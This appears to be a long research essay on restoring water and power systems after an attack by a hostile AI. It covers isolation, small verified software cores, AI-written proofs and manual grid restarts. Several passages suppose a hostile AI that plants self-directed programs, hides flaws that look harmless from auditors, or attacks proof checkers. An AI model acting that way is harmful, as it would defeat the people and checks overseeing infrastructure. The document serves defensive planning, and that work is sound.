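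Isolating systems works only if they can run alone. Operators should therefore remove hidden dependencies on shared directories, address servers, backup systems and clocks. A dependency of this kind stopped Maersk from using its backups. An operator that covers a wide area should use dedicated fibres or wavelengths for its vital systems. If it has to use a telephone company's network, it should treat that network as hostile and encrypt its traffic with a separate device. Operators should test the isolation of all their vital systems together, because testing one at a time may miss dependencies, and they should keep a paper copy of the plan. CISA (2026) also describes measures for operators that can't physically isolate their systems, but calls physical isolation the most effective way to reduce risk.

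The Australian and joint versions both concern state-sponsored attackers and criminals, and they leave gaps that would matter more with a hostile AI. Neither explains how an operator would know when it was safe to reconnect. Three months may also be too short. Even if no cleaned machine were compromised again, the imaginary city's checkers would clear only 18,000 of its 40,000 machines in 90 days, so operators would reconnect to networks that were mostly unchecked.

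The two versions also leave out the possibility that an operator's service could help the attacker. For example, an electricity company that set its target based on its customers' needs might supply power to a data centre where the AI was still running.

Isolation may also be less effective against an AI. A criminal who controls malware from outside loses that control when the operator cuts the link, but an AI might leave behind a program that can make its own decisions. Most industrial controllers are too small to run a capable model, though a server on the same isolated network might be able to. A complete rebuild would remove the program if the spare equipment and offline copies were clean, but staff could bring it back on the memory sticks they use to move data in and out of the network. The joint advice warns about this and adds that the machines that scan the sticks may not be getting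 updates.

The two versions also don't settle which operator should go first. The joint advice warns that operators will compete for suppliers, fuel, chemicals and incident responders, and tells them to check that their contracts give them priority support. Priority contracts, like poaching analysts, only move help from one company to another. The shortage would ease if operators needed less help, and that depends on how small they can make the minimum operating state.

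## How far a function can be cut back to an auditable core

CI Fortify asks operators to work out a minimum operating state. After an attack by a hostile AI, that state must also be small enough for the available checkers to audit. This is hard because a service that does very little for its customers can still run on a great deal of software.

### What belongs to the trusted computing base

A system's *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. Suppose a waterworks controls a pump from an ordinary office computer. The pump program may be only a few thousand lines long, but the operating system can overwrite the program's memory, so the operating system belongs to the base too. So do the drivers, the firmware, the processor and the compiler, which translated the program's source code into machine instructions. A spreadsheet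 on the same computer is outside the base only if the operating system reliably stops it from interfering with the pump program.

One flaw anywhere in the base may be enough for an attacker, so auditors can't check only the parts that look most important. Their work therefore grows at least in proportion to the size of the base, and it can grow faster because two pieces of code that are each harmless may do damage together.

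### Cutting back step by step

Planners begin by stating the essential output, preferably as something that staff can measure. For the waterworks, this might be a reservoir depth of between two and four metres. Keeping the SCADA system running would be a poor choice, because it would protect everything the system does, including functions that aren't essential. Planners can then check, for each component, whether the output would fail without it.

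| Step | At the waterworks | What leaves the trusted computing base | What staff lose or take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the essential output | Keep the reservoir between 2 and 4 metres deep | Nothing yet | Arguments about what doesn't count |
| Remove features | Drop trend charts, leak prediction and billing | The programs and databases behind them | Leaks take longer to find |
| Remove connections | Unplug the office network and the maker's remote access | Network drivers and remote login software | Engineers have to travel to the site |
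| Replace general-purpose software | Swap the office computer for a controller that only reads the level and switches the pump | The desktop operating system | The controller can't do any other job |
| Hand the rest to people | Test the water and set the chlorine dose by hand | The dosing program and its sensors | Someone visits several times a day |

Removing a feature has to mean removing its code, because a setting that only hides a menu leaves code that an attacker may still be able to run. Auditors therefore need a version of the software built without the feature. Unplugging a connection also makes the remaining flaws harder to reach. A flaw in a pump controller matters much less if an attacker has to enter the pumping station to exploit it.

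Replacing general-purpose software is the hardest step in an emergency, because a single-purpose version may not exist. Programmers working in a hurry would make new mistakes, and they might be working on compromised machines. Operators would do better to build and test the single-purpose version beforehand and store it with their spare equipment. They can add the missing features later, as in the ranking example, where the rest of banking came back after the payments core.

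### The audit budget

A simple formula gives the time that a team needs to read the code that remains:

days = lines × passes ÷ (reviewers × hours a day × lines an hour)

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, has roughly 40 million lines of source code. If 300 reviewers each read 150 lines an hour for five hours a day, together they would cover 225,000 lines a day and need about 356 days to read all of it twice. Much of Linux consists of drivers for equipment that any one machine doesn't have. If the waterworks used a twentieth of the code, the reviewers could finish in about 18 days, but they would not have read the firmware, the compiler or the pump program.

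For a core of 10,000 lines, the formula gives an audit time of less than half an hour. That is unrealistic, because each of the 300 reviewers would read only 67 lines and nobody would understand the whole core. A team of four could read the core twice in about seven days, so the 300 reviewers could form 75 teams and audit 75 different cores in the same week. A country that had agreed on standard cores for its pumps, breakers and clinics might audit most of them in a month.

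These sizes and speeds are realistic for small systems and careful readers. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls everything else. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). The team of four could read it twice in just over six days. The reading speed is close to the 125 to 150 lines an hour that Michael Fagan gave for the code inspections he introduced at IBM in the 1970s. At the slower speed, the 40 million lines would take 427 days.

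Code can contain flaws that people miss even after many of them have read it. The seL4 team found 160 bugs in its C code, 16 through testing and 144 while trying to prove the code correct, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015). Universities use xv6, a kernel of 6,657 lines, for teaching, so many students and teachers have read its code. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) set out to prove it correct in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they still found ten bugs in the kernel and another in one of its programs. In one case, each line looks reasonable when read alone, but the kernel briefly released a lock before it had finished deleting a file. If another program created and deleted a file at that moment, the kernel could lose track of a file record until the next restart.

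Those bugs were accidents, while a hostile AI would choose a flaw that looks harmless. If each pass through the code has an even chance of catching such a flaw, reviewers would miss it one time in four after two passes and about one time in thirty after five. The team of four could read its 10,000 lines five times in 17 days, but 300 reviewers would need almost 900 days to read 40 million lines five times. The real chance of missing the flaw may be higher, because reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A small core therefore saves time and lets reviewers read the code enough times, or check it with stronger methods than reading.

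### What small systems have achieved

The strongest method is formal verification, in which people write a mathematical proof that the code does what a specification requires and a computer checks the proof. It has taken a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) puts the proofs for the seL4 kernel and their supporting files at some 200,000 lines, more than 20 for every line of the kernel, and the effort at about 22 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives a lower figure of about 12 person-years, or $350 a line, probably because it leaves out tools that the team could reuse. Adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of further proof work.

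The seL4 kernel does little more than isolate programs from one another and control what they can access. Programs outside the kernel handle complex jobs such as memory management, and the kernel's proofs don't cover them. The kernel helps with recovery because it can remove those programs from the trusted computing base of a more important function.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this idea on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Professional hackers first attacked an ordinary quadcopter. They got in through its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The project then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with seL4 and other verified parts. Attackers could still interrupt the camera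 but could not get from there to the flight controls, an engineer on the project told Aviation Today (*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017).

The project did the same for Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hackers had six weeks with it and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect, but they failed to disrupt its operation, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, so an operator with few proof specialists might also be able to build a system around other people's verified parts. But Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* reported that the aircraft project had $18 million and took four and a half years.

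These trials are good evidence that a small verified kernel can contain a compromised component. They are weaker evidence that it could contain a hostile AI, which might attack for longer than six weeks and try far more approaches. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS also didn't consider attackers who send seemingly valid commands. For example, a verified waterworks controller would drain the reservoir if the command came with the right password.

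Other projects have shown how much a small amount of code can do. Niklaus Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built Project Oberon, a complete operating system with its own compiler and text editor, at ETH Zurich in the late 1980s. Wirth later moved it to a simple processor of his own design, so that one person could study everything from the circuits to the editor. Alan Kay's STEPS project, which ended in 2012, tried to fit a whole personal computing system into 20,000 lines of code by inventing a small programming language for each part. Virgil Dupras designed Collapse OS for people who have to build computers from scavenged parts, and it can produce copies of itself without any other computer. The sizes in the table for these three projects are approximate.

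| System | Size | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 9,300 lines | Defence projects and some commercial products |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | Students |
| Project Oberon | About 10,000 lines, with compiler | Formerly staff and students at ETH Zurich, now mostly enthusiasts |
| STEPS | Target of 20,000 lines | Nobody outside the project, which was a research demonstration |
| Collapse OS | A few kilobytes of machine code | Hobbyists |

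Only seL4 now does work that outsiders rely on. DARPA (2025) says that the HACMS tools have reached parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries. Donaldson mentions another verified system with customers, the engine Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may access what. Its engineers report that as the code grew, their proofs became fragile enough to delay new releases. None of these systems runs a hospital or a power grid, and a minimal core for either would need drivers and application programs as well as a small kernel.

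Designers can limit the effort of proof by dividing a system into modules. Studies of seL4 suggest that this effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If so, verifying ten modules separately, each with a tenth of the specification, would take a tenth of the effort of verifying them as one. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* proposes building a whole operating system this way on top of seL4, which would isolate the modules from each other. The effort would not fall this way if the modules interacted so much that nobody could verify one without the others.

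### Proofs written by an untrusted AI

Checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 is easier than finding those two factors. Similarly, checking a proof about software is easier than writing one. People first state in a formal language the property they want, such as that the pump never runs when the reservoir is full. An AI then writes a proof in steps so small that a simple program can check each one. If the checker works, an incompetent or dishonest AI can waste time but can't get a false proof accepted, so the AI is not part of the trusted computing base.

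AI models became much better at writing machine-checked proofs within a year. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, failed to prove a theorem from seL4 that human experts had proved in three steps, even after seeing the checker's error messages. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proved one stage of a compiler correct, writing about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours (Paraskevopoulou, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, 2026). Experts had needed several months for a closely related stage, but Claude used their proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat favors the AI.

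By the summer of 2026, Kan, Kan and Ertel had used Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a mathematical framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time (*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, 2026). This took about 380 hours of model time and no human intervention. But human experts had already written the lemmas and put them in a sensible order, which is a large part of the work.

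The xv6 result is closer to what recovery would need. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed AI agents that wrote most of a proof of about 1.6 million lines in 102 days. The proof covers the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers how the hardware handles memory, interrupts and power failures. The two researchers planned the project in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

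A project of 102 days can't help in the first weeks after an attack, so the main use of this method is to prepare cores beforehand. It could still help during recovery if engineers had to change a core they had already verified. Each time the xv6 researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, whereas one change to seL4 had taken a person-year. At that speed, a utility could adapt its pump controller to a different valve and have a valid proof again the next day.

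The cost of proofs written by AI is hard to predict. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimate that using AI to prove the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4's history would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at $12.60 each. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports average costs of no more than about $1.20 a goal on two other sets of problems. At that rate, 70,000 goals would cost about $84,000, though those problems are probably easier than seL4's. The original human effort cost about $3 million, at $350 a line. AI looks cheaper on all of these estimates, but they differ by up to a factor of about 20.

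Some of the money also goes to attempts that fail. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents tried to produce whole verified software projects. With GPT-5.5 on a medium setting, they spent $928 and finished two. On the highest setting they spent $2,865 and finished 27, which lowered the cost per finished project from $464 to about $106. Agents that failed tended to use up the rest of their budget on proofs they never completed. A country with little computing power would need to set limits in advance and decide which cores get the expensive attempts.

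Defenders may also be unable to use the best models, as happened to Hugging Face when providers' safety filters blocked its requests. Kan and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, on 40 lemmas with short proofs. It proved all 40 but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7, and it often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines. A stored copy of a downloadable model would therefore be useful for repairs and small modules, but probably not yet for proving a new kernel from scratch.

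### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can confirm that a program has the property people wrote down, but it can't confirm that they wrote down the right one. At the waterworks, a program that never switches the pump on would satisfy a rule that the reservoir must never overflow. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge the same gap in their theorem, which limits what xv6 may display but would also hold if xv6 displayed nothing. They address this by running the system and watching it respond. Their proof also doesn't rule out one program leaking another's data, so a hospital could not rely on it to show that patient records stay private.

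Even specialists make mistakes in specifications. Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, says that it found three bugs in a cryptographic library that its maker, Cryspen, had presented as verified, including two in the mathematical specification itself. The two companies were in a public dispute at the time, so this is one side's account. Code outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on lean-zip, a verified file-compression program. The agent found no memory errors in the verified part, but it found a crash in an unverified component and a serious flaw in the runtime, the supporting software that every program written in Lean depends on.

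The danger is greater when an AI writes the specification as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies existing code, writes the specifications and proves the theorems with almost no human work. It produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, so it is useful for finding flaws. But theorems that nobody has read give little assurance about a core, because some may be trivially true.

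A hostile AI might also attack the checker, and most proof tools were designed to catch honest mistakes rather than attacks. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that some of these tools can run arbitrary code while they read a proof, and that others let the author switch off checking for part of it. The developers of Agda, a proof tool, had recorded 83 bugs that let users prove false statements and had fixed 74 of them. Defenders can reduce the risk by writing the final theorem by hand, running the AI on a separate machine, and passing its finished proof to a program that only checks proofs. Auditors can then focus mainly on that program and the specification.

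The specification isn't always much shorter than the program. CompCert, a verified compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 4,000 lines defining the programming languages it works with. People have to read only the part of those 4,000 lines that defines the source and target languages. The team of four could read all 4,000 lines twice in under three days and leave the 32,000 lines of proof to the proof checker.

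### Danzig, Geer and the case for doing less with computers

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, recommends stripping down critical systems so that they do less and have fewer weaknesses. The title of his 2014 report, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, refers to computers, because the features that make them useful also make them dangerous. He would also put people and non-digital equipment at important points, use alternatives that don't all share the same flaws, and design systems to get worse gradually instead of failing at once. FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014) quotes him as saying the government should "forsake some efficiencies, speed or capabilities" in critical systems.

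Danzig's (2015) argument depends on the claim that defenders can't make ordinary systems safe by fixing flaws one at a time. He supports this with results from a hacking contest, where competitors broke into widely used software through 21 separate flaws, five of them in Windows. If skilled people can always find another flaw in a large program, owners of critical systems should assume that attackers will get in, and should leave them fewer functions to exploit. Critics could reply that software makers fixed those flaws afterwards, but fixes protect home computers better than a waterworks that can't install an update for months.

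In *A Rubicon* (2018), the security researcher Dan Geer proposes that societies keep ways of doing essential things that don't use digital systems at all. He reasons that anyone put at risk by a dependence must either give it up or reduce the risk. As more services rely on the same digital systems, one failure can take down all of them, including the intended backups. Societies have to act while the alternatives still exist, because a country can't recreate a paper process in a crisis once the last staff who know it have retired. The alternatives also need regular use to stay in working order. In an earlier essay for ACM Queue, Geer treats people who refuse digital services as a safeguard for everyone else, since they give businesses a reason to maintain the alternatives. *Giving Up On Cybersecurity*, a law review article, calls keeping such alternatives "low-tech redundancy".

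Danzig's stripped-down system is still a computer, so it serves many people quickly but fails if the audit missed something. Geer's alternatives would survive even if every computer were compromised, but they are slower and need trained people all the time. Making proofs easier to produce strengthens Danzig's case more than Geer's, because a small system then takes less work to check. Geer's alternatives would still be needed during the days or weeks before a checked core is ready.

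### Objections

Cutting back makes services less efficient. A utility that gives up remote control of 200 pumping stations has to pay staff to visit them every year, for an attack that may never come. Running the full system normally and keeping the small core in storage would cost far less, but staff would have little practice with the core, and small differences between it and the plant could build up unnoticed. Running one station on the core each month would be a reasonable compromise, and would give the core the regular use that Geer thinks alternatives need.

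Manual work also depends on skills that may have disappeared. Operators who have always worked from screens may never have started a pump by hand, and the colleagues who could teach them are retiring. Expertise in proofs may also become rarer. Donaldson expects AI help to leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know enough to be effective. Having fewer experts would matter after an attack, when defenders would need someone who could judge whether a specification was right and would have no AI they could trust to explain it.

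Some populations are also too large to serve by hand. Suppose a benefits agency pays five million people once a month, over 20 working days, and a clerk can process 100 payments a day. The agency would need 2,500 trained clerks. The minimal core could instead be a short program that repeated last month's payments, with clerks handling only the people whose circumstances had changed. If those were 2 per cent of recipients, 50 clerks would be enough. For services on this scale, a small program is often a better fallback than paper, so planners should not assume that manual work is always the safe choice.

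The hardest objection to answer is that even a perfect proof about software means little if the processor has a hidden flaw or an attacker has altered the firmware that starts the machine. Hardware that nobody has tampered with can also break the assumptions behind a proof. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one location can change data stored next to it, which is the basis of an attack called Rowhammer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the official model of the processor they were using, and a bug in xv6 that had stayed hidden because the developers had tested xv6 only on a simulated machine. They state that their result depends on the hardware matching their model.

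Proofs can cover some of the hardware. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed AI agents to prove a circuit design correct and sent it to be manufactured as a chip, working evenings and weekends for some weeks. Such a proof doesn't show that the factory built the design faithfully. Defenders could run the same core on processors from two unrelated makers and stop the pump if the outputs disagreed, which would catch a flaw that only one processor had. They could also use very simple old chips. The Z80, one of the processors that Collapse OS runs on, dates from 1976 and has about 8,500 transistors, while a modern phone's processor has billions. Specialists could compare a Z80 with a known good chip under a microscope, and it is fast enough to read a water level and switch a pump.

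## Electricity: restarting and running the grid with little computing

Engineers ran power grids for decades without computers. In the early twentieth century, mechanical governors kept each generator at the right speed and operators coordinated by telephone, according to *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Digital controls later let companies send more power through the same lines, with less room for error. A grid that goes back to governors and telephones can still work, but it has to carry less power.

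### A black start, step by step

A *black start* restarts a dead grid using generators that need no outside electricity. Most large power stations can't start without outside electricity, because they need it to run their pumps and fans. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) quotes an engineer who says that any generator above 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to start it.

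Operators begin by calling power stations, neighbouring grids and, in the United States, a regional coordinator who has to approve their strategy. Meanwhile, staff travel to the substations, where switches and transformers connect the lines. The black-start generators, usually diesel, gas or hydroelectric, then start up. At one American utility, plant staff who can't reach the control room start theirs without waiting for orders, but don't connect them to the grid until an operator tells them to.

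Next, the operators build a *cranking path*, a chain of lines and substations that carries power from the first generator to a larger plant. At each substation someone closes a breaker, the heavy switch that connects a line. The operators connect small blocks of customers along the way, because a long line with no customers raises the voltage and a generator supplying almost no power is hard to keep steady.

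Each new block slows the generators and lowers the frequency of the current, which has to stay close to 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Governors respond by giving more power as the frequency drops. With a typical setting, called 5 per cent droop, the frequency settles lower by

0.05 × normal frequency × load added ÷ capacity of the running generators

Suppose an island has 200 megawatts of generators running at 60 hertz. Connecting 10 megawatts of customers lowers the frequency by 0.15 hertz, which is harmless. Connecting 100 megawatts would lower it by 1.5 hertz, and protective devices would start disconnecting customers before it fell that far. The frequency initially dips further than the formula gives, because governors take a few seconds to react. Districts that have been dark for hours also draw more power than usual at first, since every refrigerator and heater starts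 at once. Operators therefore set one generator, at first the black-start unit, to return the frequency to normal after each connection, and keep some of its capacity spare.

Some customers get power early because delay would do harm. A nuclear plant needs outside electricity soon after a blackout, even though it will not generate any for some time. Its reactor still gives off heat after shutting down, and without outside power the cooling depends on emergency generators. American utilities also give priority to the compressors that push gas through pipelines. Some gas-fired power stations can't run without them, so this is another dependency loop.

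To join two islands, staff match their frequency, voltage and timing and then close a breaker between them. A mistake can damage generators. US reliability rules treat the black start as complete when the need to keep frequency and voltage steady no longer determines which customers operators connect next. Automatic generation control, software that adjusts power stations every few seconds, can then take over. FERC, the US energy regulator, recommended in its 2016 review that companies practise this handover.

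| Step | Computing that normally helps | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what still works | Control-room displays | Calls, staff at chosen substations, paper diagrams |
| Start the first generators | The plant's control system | Plant staff using local controls, or a different black-start plant |
| Power up the cranking path | Remote control of breakers | Staff who close breakers on site |
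| Add small loads | Live readings of frequency and voltage | Readings by phone, with a spreadsheet or printed table |
| Supply priority customers | Remote control of breakers | The same field staff, with a list agreed beforehand |
| Join the islands | Readings from both sides | Trained staff with instruments at the substation |
| Return to normal running | Automatic generation control and network analysis | Phone instructions to power stations, for a time |

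The replacements still leave some computers in place. Many generators now have digital governors, and many of the protective relays that detect faults and open breakers are digital too. These devices work locally, so they keep working without the control room, but an attacker could have altered them earlier.

### What eight utilities told the regulators

FERC and NERC followed up the 2016 review a year later with a study of restarting the grid without SCADA or an *energy management system*, the software that estimates the state of a grid and tests what would happen if a part failed. All eight utilities they asked agreed to take part. They had looked for competent companies with experience of blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, so these utilities were probably better prepared than most.

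The study team read the companies' plans, visited each of them and asked how they would cope in five situations:

1. Some substations stop sending data.
2. Most substations stop sending data, for example because their batteries run out before the restart begins.
3. The whole SCADA or energy management system fails.
4. The link for exchanging live data with other companies fails.
5. The control system of a generator needed for the restart fails.

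All eight companies said they could still restore power, but that it would take longer, especially in the later stages and wherever several groups had to coordinate. The companies were assessing themselves, and most had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills, though a few had begun to by 2016. The study therefore shows that experienced operators believe a manual restart is possible and can describe how they would do it, but it is much weaker evidence that they would succeed.

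Voice communication limited everything else. Staff would have to relay by voice each reading or command that SCADA normally carries. If 60 substations each reported their voltages every 15 minutes and each call took two minutes, the control room would need eight people constantly on the phone just to take the readings. The utilities expected ordinary mobile networks to be overloaded. They also warned that satellite phones might have too little capacity in a large emergency and that the delay on the line makes conversation harder. Most preferred equipment they owned, and all the utilities with field crews had their own radio or other wireless systems for reaching those crews.

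A manual restart would also need many more people in the field. Utilities planned to send their most skilled staff to do the switching, then replace them with people who could read the meters so that the skilled staff could move on. Some would use construction crews for this, though these crews need refresher training. Most expected heavy traffic to delay their staff, and one had arranged helicopters. Most substations have no food or water for a long stay, and nearby hotels might have no power either. In the control room, "pinners" at some companies would use coloured pins or markers on a paper diagram to show which lines are live.

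Backup power would run short if the restart took longer than planned. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight companies thought a full restoration could take more than a day even with SCADA working. Some had installed generators at every substation on their restoration paths. Refuelling the generators also depends on electricity, because depot pumps need it and, as one utility pointed out, delivery trucks might be stuck behind electric garage doors.

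Analysis matters less at first than later. The software that estimates the grid's state is useless while most of the grid is dead, so operators would rely on studies made beforehand. As islands join, the number of possible failures grows too fast for people to analyze by hand. One company planned to keep a model on a separate computer and update it every few hours with readings from the field, which is far slower than the normal system but much better than nothing.

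The utilities also said they might keep their islands separate if they did not know whether the cause of a cyberattack was gone. A second attack would then black out one island instead of the whole region. This would suit recovery from a hostile AI, although separate islands can't share spare capacity.

If an attack disabled the digital controls of the generator holding an island's frequency, the companies would switch to another generator or another island. That works when the fault is in one machine, but a hostile AI could disable every controller of the same model, so the substitutes would need controls from different makers. FERC's 2016 review found a similar weakness in companies' plans for replacing computers. Companies sometimes assumed that suppliers would have the hardware and overlooked the need to replace several systems from one supplier at the same time.

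### RADICS on Plum Island

In the RADICS exercises (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), engineers carried out their response on live equipment, whereas the eight utilities had described what they would do. DARPA (2015) set the research programme the goal of restoring power within seven days of an attack that overwhelmed utilities' ability to recover. At the time, the agency thought such a recovery "could take many weeks", according to FedTech (2015), and it wanted tools that would work even if utilities had not installed them before the attack.

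The programme ran seven exercises. The later ones, from 2018 to 2020, took place on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island where engineers could build a real grid isolated from the public one. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* describes the seven-day exercise of November 2018, which involved more than 100 people. The scenario began a month after an attack had blacked out the region, by which time the backup batteries were flat. Utility staff had to start two small grids with diesel generators and keep power on in one old building, which the US Energy Secretary had declared critical.

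The team running Utility B, one of the two imaginary companies, assumed that its computers were compromised and restored the first power by sending people out to flip the switches, Sobczak reports. Attacks continued throughout the recovery. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* says that some of the 40 or 50 breakers were compromised, and that on the sixth day a program that wipes data forced the teams to rebuild many of their network settings. Utility B lost its power that day, so the operators had to bring electricity to the building from the other utility, one substation at a time, which they did by the end of the seventh day.

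The seven days are weak evidence of how long a real recovery would take. The organisers made the attacks harder whenever the defenders did well, so the defenders were almost bound to finish close to the deadline. The defenders also restored power to only one building, through a few substations, while a national grid has thousands. The exercise is better evidence of what slows people down.

False readings were one cause of delay. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, explains in DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that a compromised grid could show that a substation has power when it has none, so nobody would try to restore it. Some of the researchers' tools avoided this by ignoring the grid's digital signals and measuring physical effects, such as the hum of a live line. The researchers also lost a whole day of the seven-day exercise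 pursuing a quirk of the grid that they had mistaken for an attack.

Several tools rested on assumptions that failed outside the laboratory. One was a balloon that could detect live lines from 500 feet up, but rain grounded it on the day reporters came to see it. Others worked only when their inventors came to adjust them. The inventors were a ferry ride away, so the wait was an hour or two each time, but Defense One notes that in a real blackout the few experts might take days to arrive. In Roehrs (2020), *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*, Tim Yardley, who led the work on the test grid, says that some tools depended on assumptions that "likely wouldn't hold" in a real emergency. The researchers had time to fix such problems between exercises. The last exercise, in October 2020, included three utilities, and volunteers from power companies and the National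 Guard operated the tools themselves.

Most claims about how well particular tools worked come from people with an interest in them. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) says that the GridState monitoring system had given an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise up to then, but its author is the chief scientist of the association that developed the system. Defense One reports Weiss as saying that some unnamed tools had not performed as planned. DARPA itself says that a Carnegie Mellon University program can build a model of a grid in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop, work that takes days or weeks by hand. If the program worked as well on an unfamiliar grid with missing data, it would fill the gap in analysis that the eight utilities described.

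T&D World also explains that teams on Plum Island could bring a component back and see it reinfected almost at once if they connected it to one that was still infected. Most breakers, however, have a switch that sets them to local control, which makes them ignore commands from SCADA. A technician can therefore use the switch to protect a breaker from remote attack without first checking the control room's software. The relay beside the breaker may still need checking, because it can open the breaker itself.

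### Ukraine in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) calls this the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. The attackers had stolen passwords and probably spent at least six months inside the networks. They then used the companies' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations.

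They also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They permanently ruined the converters that link substation equipment to the network by sending them faulty firmware, wiped computers, and swamped one company's call centre with thousands of calls. According to *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016), the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and cut off a control centre's backup power.

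Staff still restored all service in three to six hours, according to SANS, by going to the substations, switching them to manual and closing the breakers by hand. Restoring the computers took much longer. More than two months after the attack, the sites were still running under "constrained operations", according to a US government report quoted by NDTV. Sobczak and Behr say the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

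Ukraine's recovery is the best real evidence that people can run part of a grid for months without full automation. It doesn't show that they could restart a dead grid, because the attackers hit only local distribution companies. The high-voltage grid that fed those companies stayed live, so operators could restore power to a district by closing a breaker. The weather was also unusually mild, and Ukrainians were used to power cuts. SANS warns that companies that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large areas by hand.

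The Ukrainian experience suggests that, after a hostile AI attack, restoring electricity should be treated separately from restoring the computers that normally control it. If a power company can run its grid by hand for two months, its SCADA servers can wait while checkers work on the hospitals' machines. The harm rate for SCADA is then low at first and rises as staff tire and equipment needs repair.

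### The ladder of grid control

Operators could return to normal one level at a time, adding computing only when the next level needed it. The most direct evidence on the order comes from *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), published by the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of companies that run high-voltage lines. NATF asked its members which of 11 capabilities they would need most if energy management systems were lost completely across several regions for several days.

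Voice communication with other organisations came first, and with the company's own staff second. *Area control error* was third. It is a measure of the gap between the power a company is exchanging with its neighbours and the amount it agreed to exchange, adjusted for frequency. Frequency readings were fourth, and monitoring and control of the transmission system fifth. Sending people to substations came only seventh, although they would do the work of SCADA. State estimation was eighth, and forecasting of demand and wind came last.

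The survey was small. It asked about keeping a live grid running, so its ranking is a better guide to the middle of a recovery than to its beginning. In a black start, area control error isn't useful until an island has a neighbour to exchange power with, and people at substations matter from the first hour. NATF also warns that companies can't work manually indefinitely, because the same people have to run the grid and repair it.

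The ladder below combines NATF's ranking with the 2017 study. The division into five levels is an illustration, not an industry standard.

| Level | What operators can do | Computing it needs | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voice and local switches | Restart, run islands and supply priority customers | Voice links, generator controls, protective relays | Speed, and capacity for all customers |
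| 2. Basic SCADA | See and switch important substations from the control room | A few servers and data links | Automatic balancing |
| 3. Automatic generation control | Hold frequency and exchanges with neighbours steady | Readings of frequency and of the lines to neighbours, links to power stations | Warning of which failure would overload other lines |
| 4. Full energy management system | Run lines close to their limits | Readings from the whole grid and an accurate model of it | The cheapest mix of power stations |
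| 5. Electricity markets | Choose power stations by price | Bids, forecasts and accounts shared by many companies | Nothing |

A company can start at the second level with much less than its old SCADA system. The 2017 study recommends a small extra application that collects data from a limited number of substations. If the data links can send only readings, not commands, an attacker who breaks in could mislead the operators but not open a breaker. Remote control can wait until people have checked the machines that send the commands.

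Guttromson and colleagues tried to estimate the drawbacks of staying on the lower levels. In a simplified model of the western United States grid at peak demand, they let each power station's output drift by up to 15 per cent from its planned level, as might happen if nobody could coordinate the stations. The flows on the main lines varied enough to overload some of them, raising the risk that one failure would set off others. Operators without communications would therefore have to send less power over long distances, and customers far from a power station might face rationing. Running a grid with no communication at all, even by voice, would need so much new equipment that Guttromson and colleagues considered it unfeasible.

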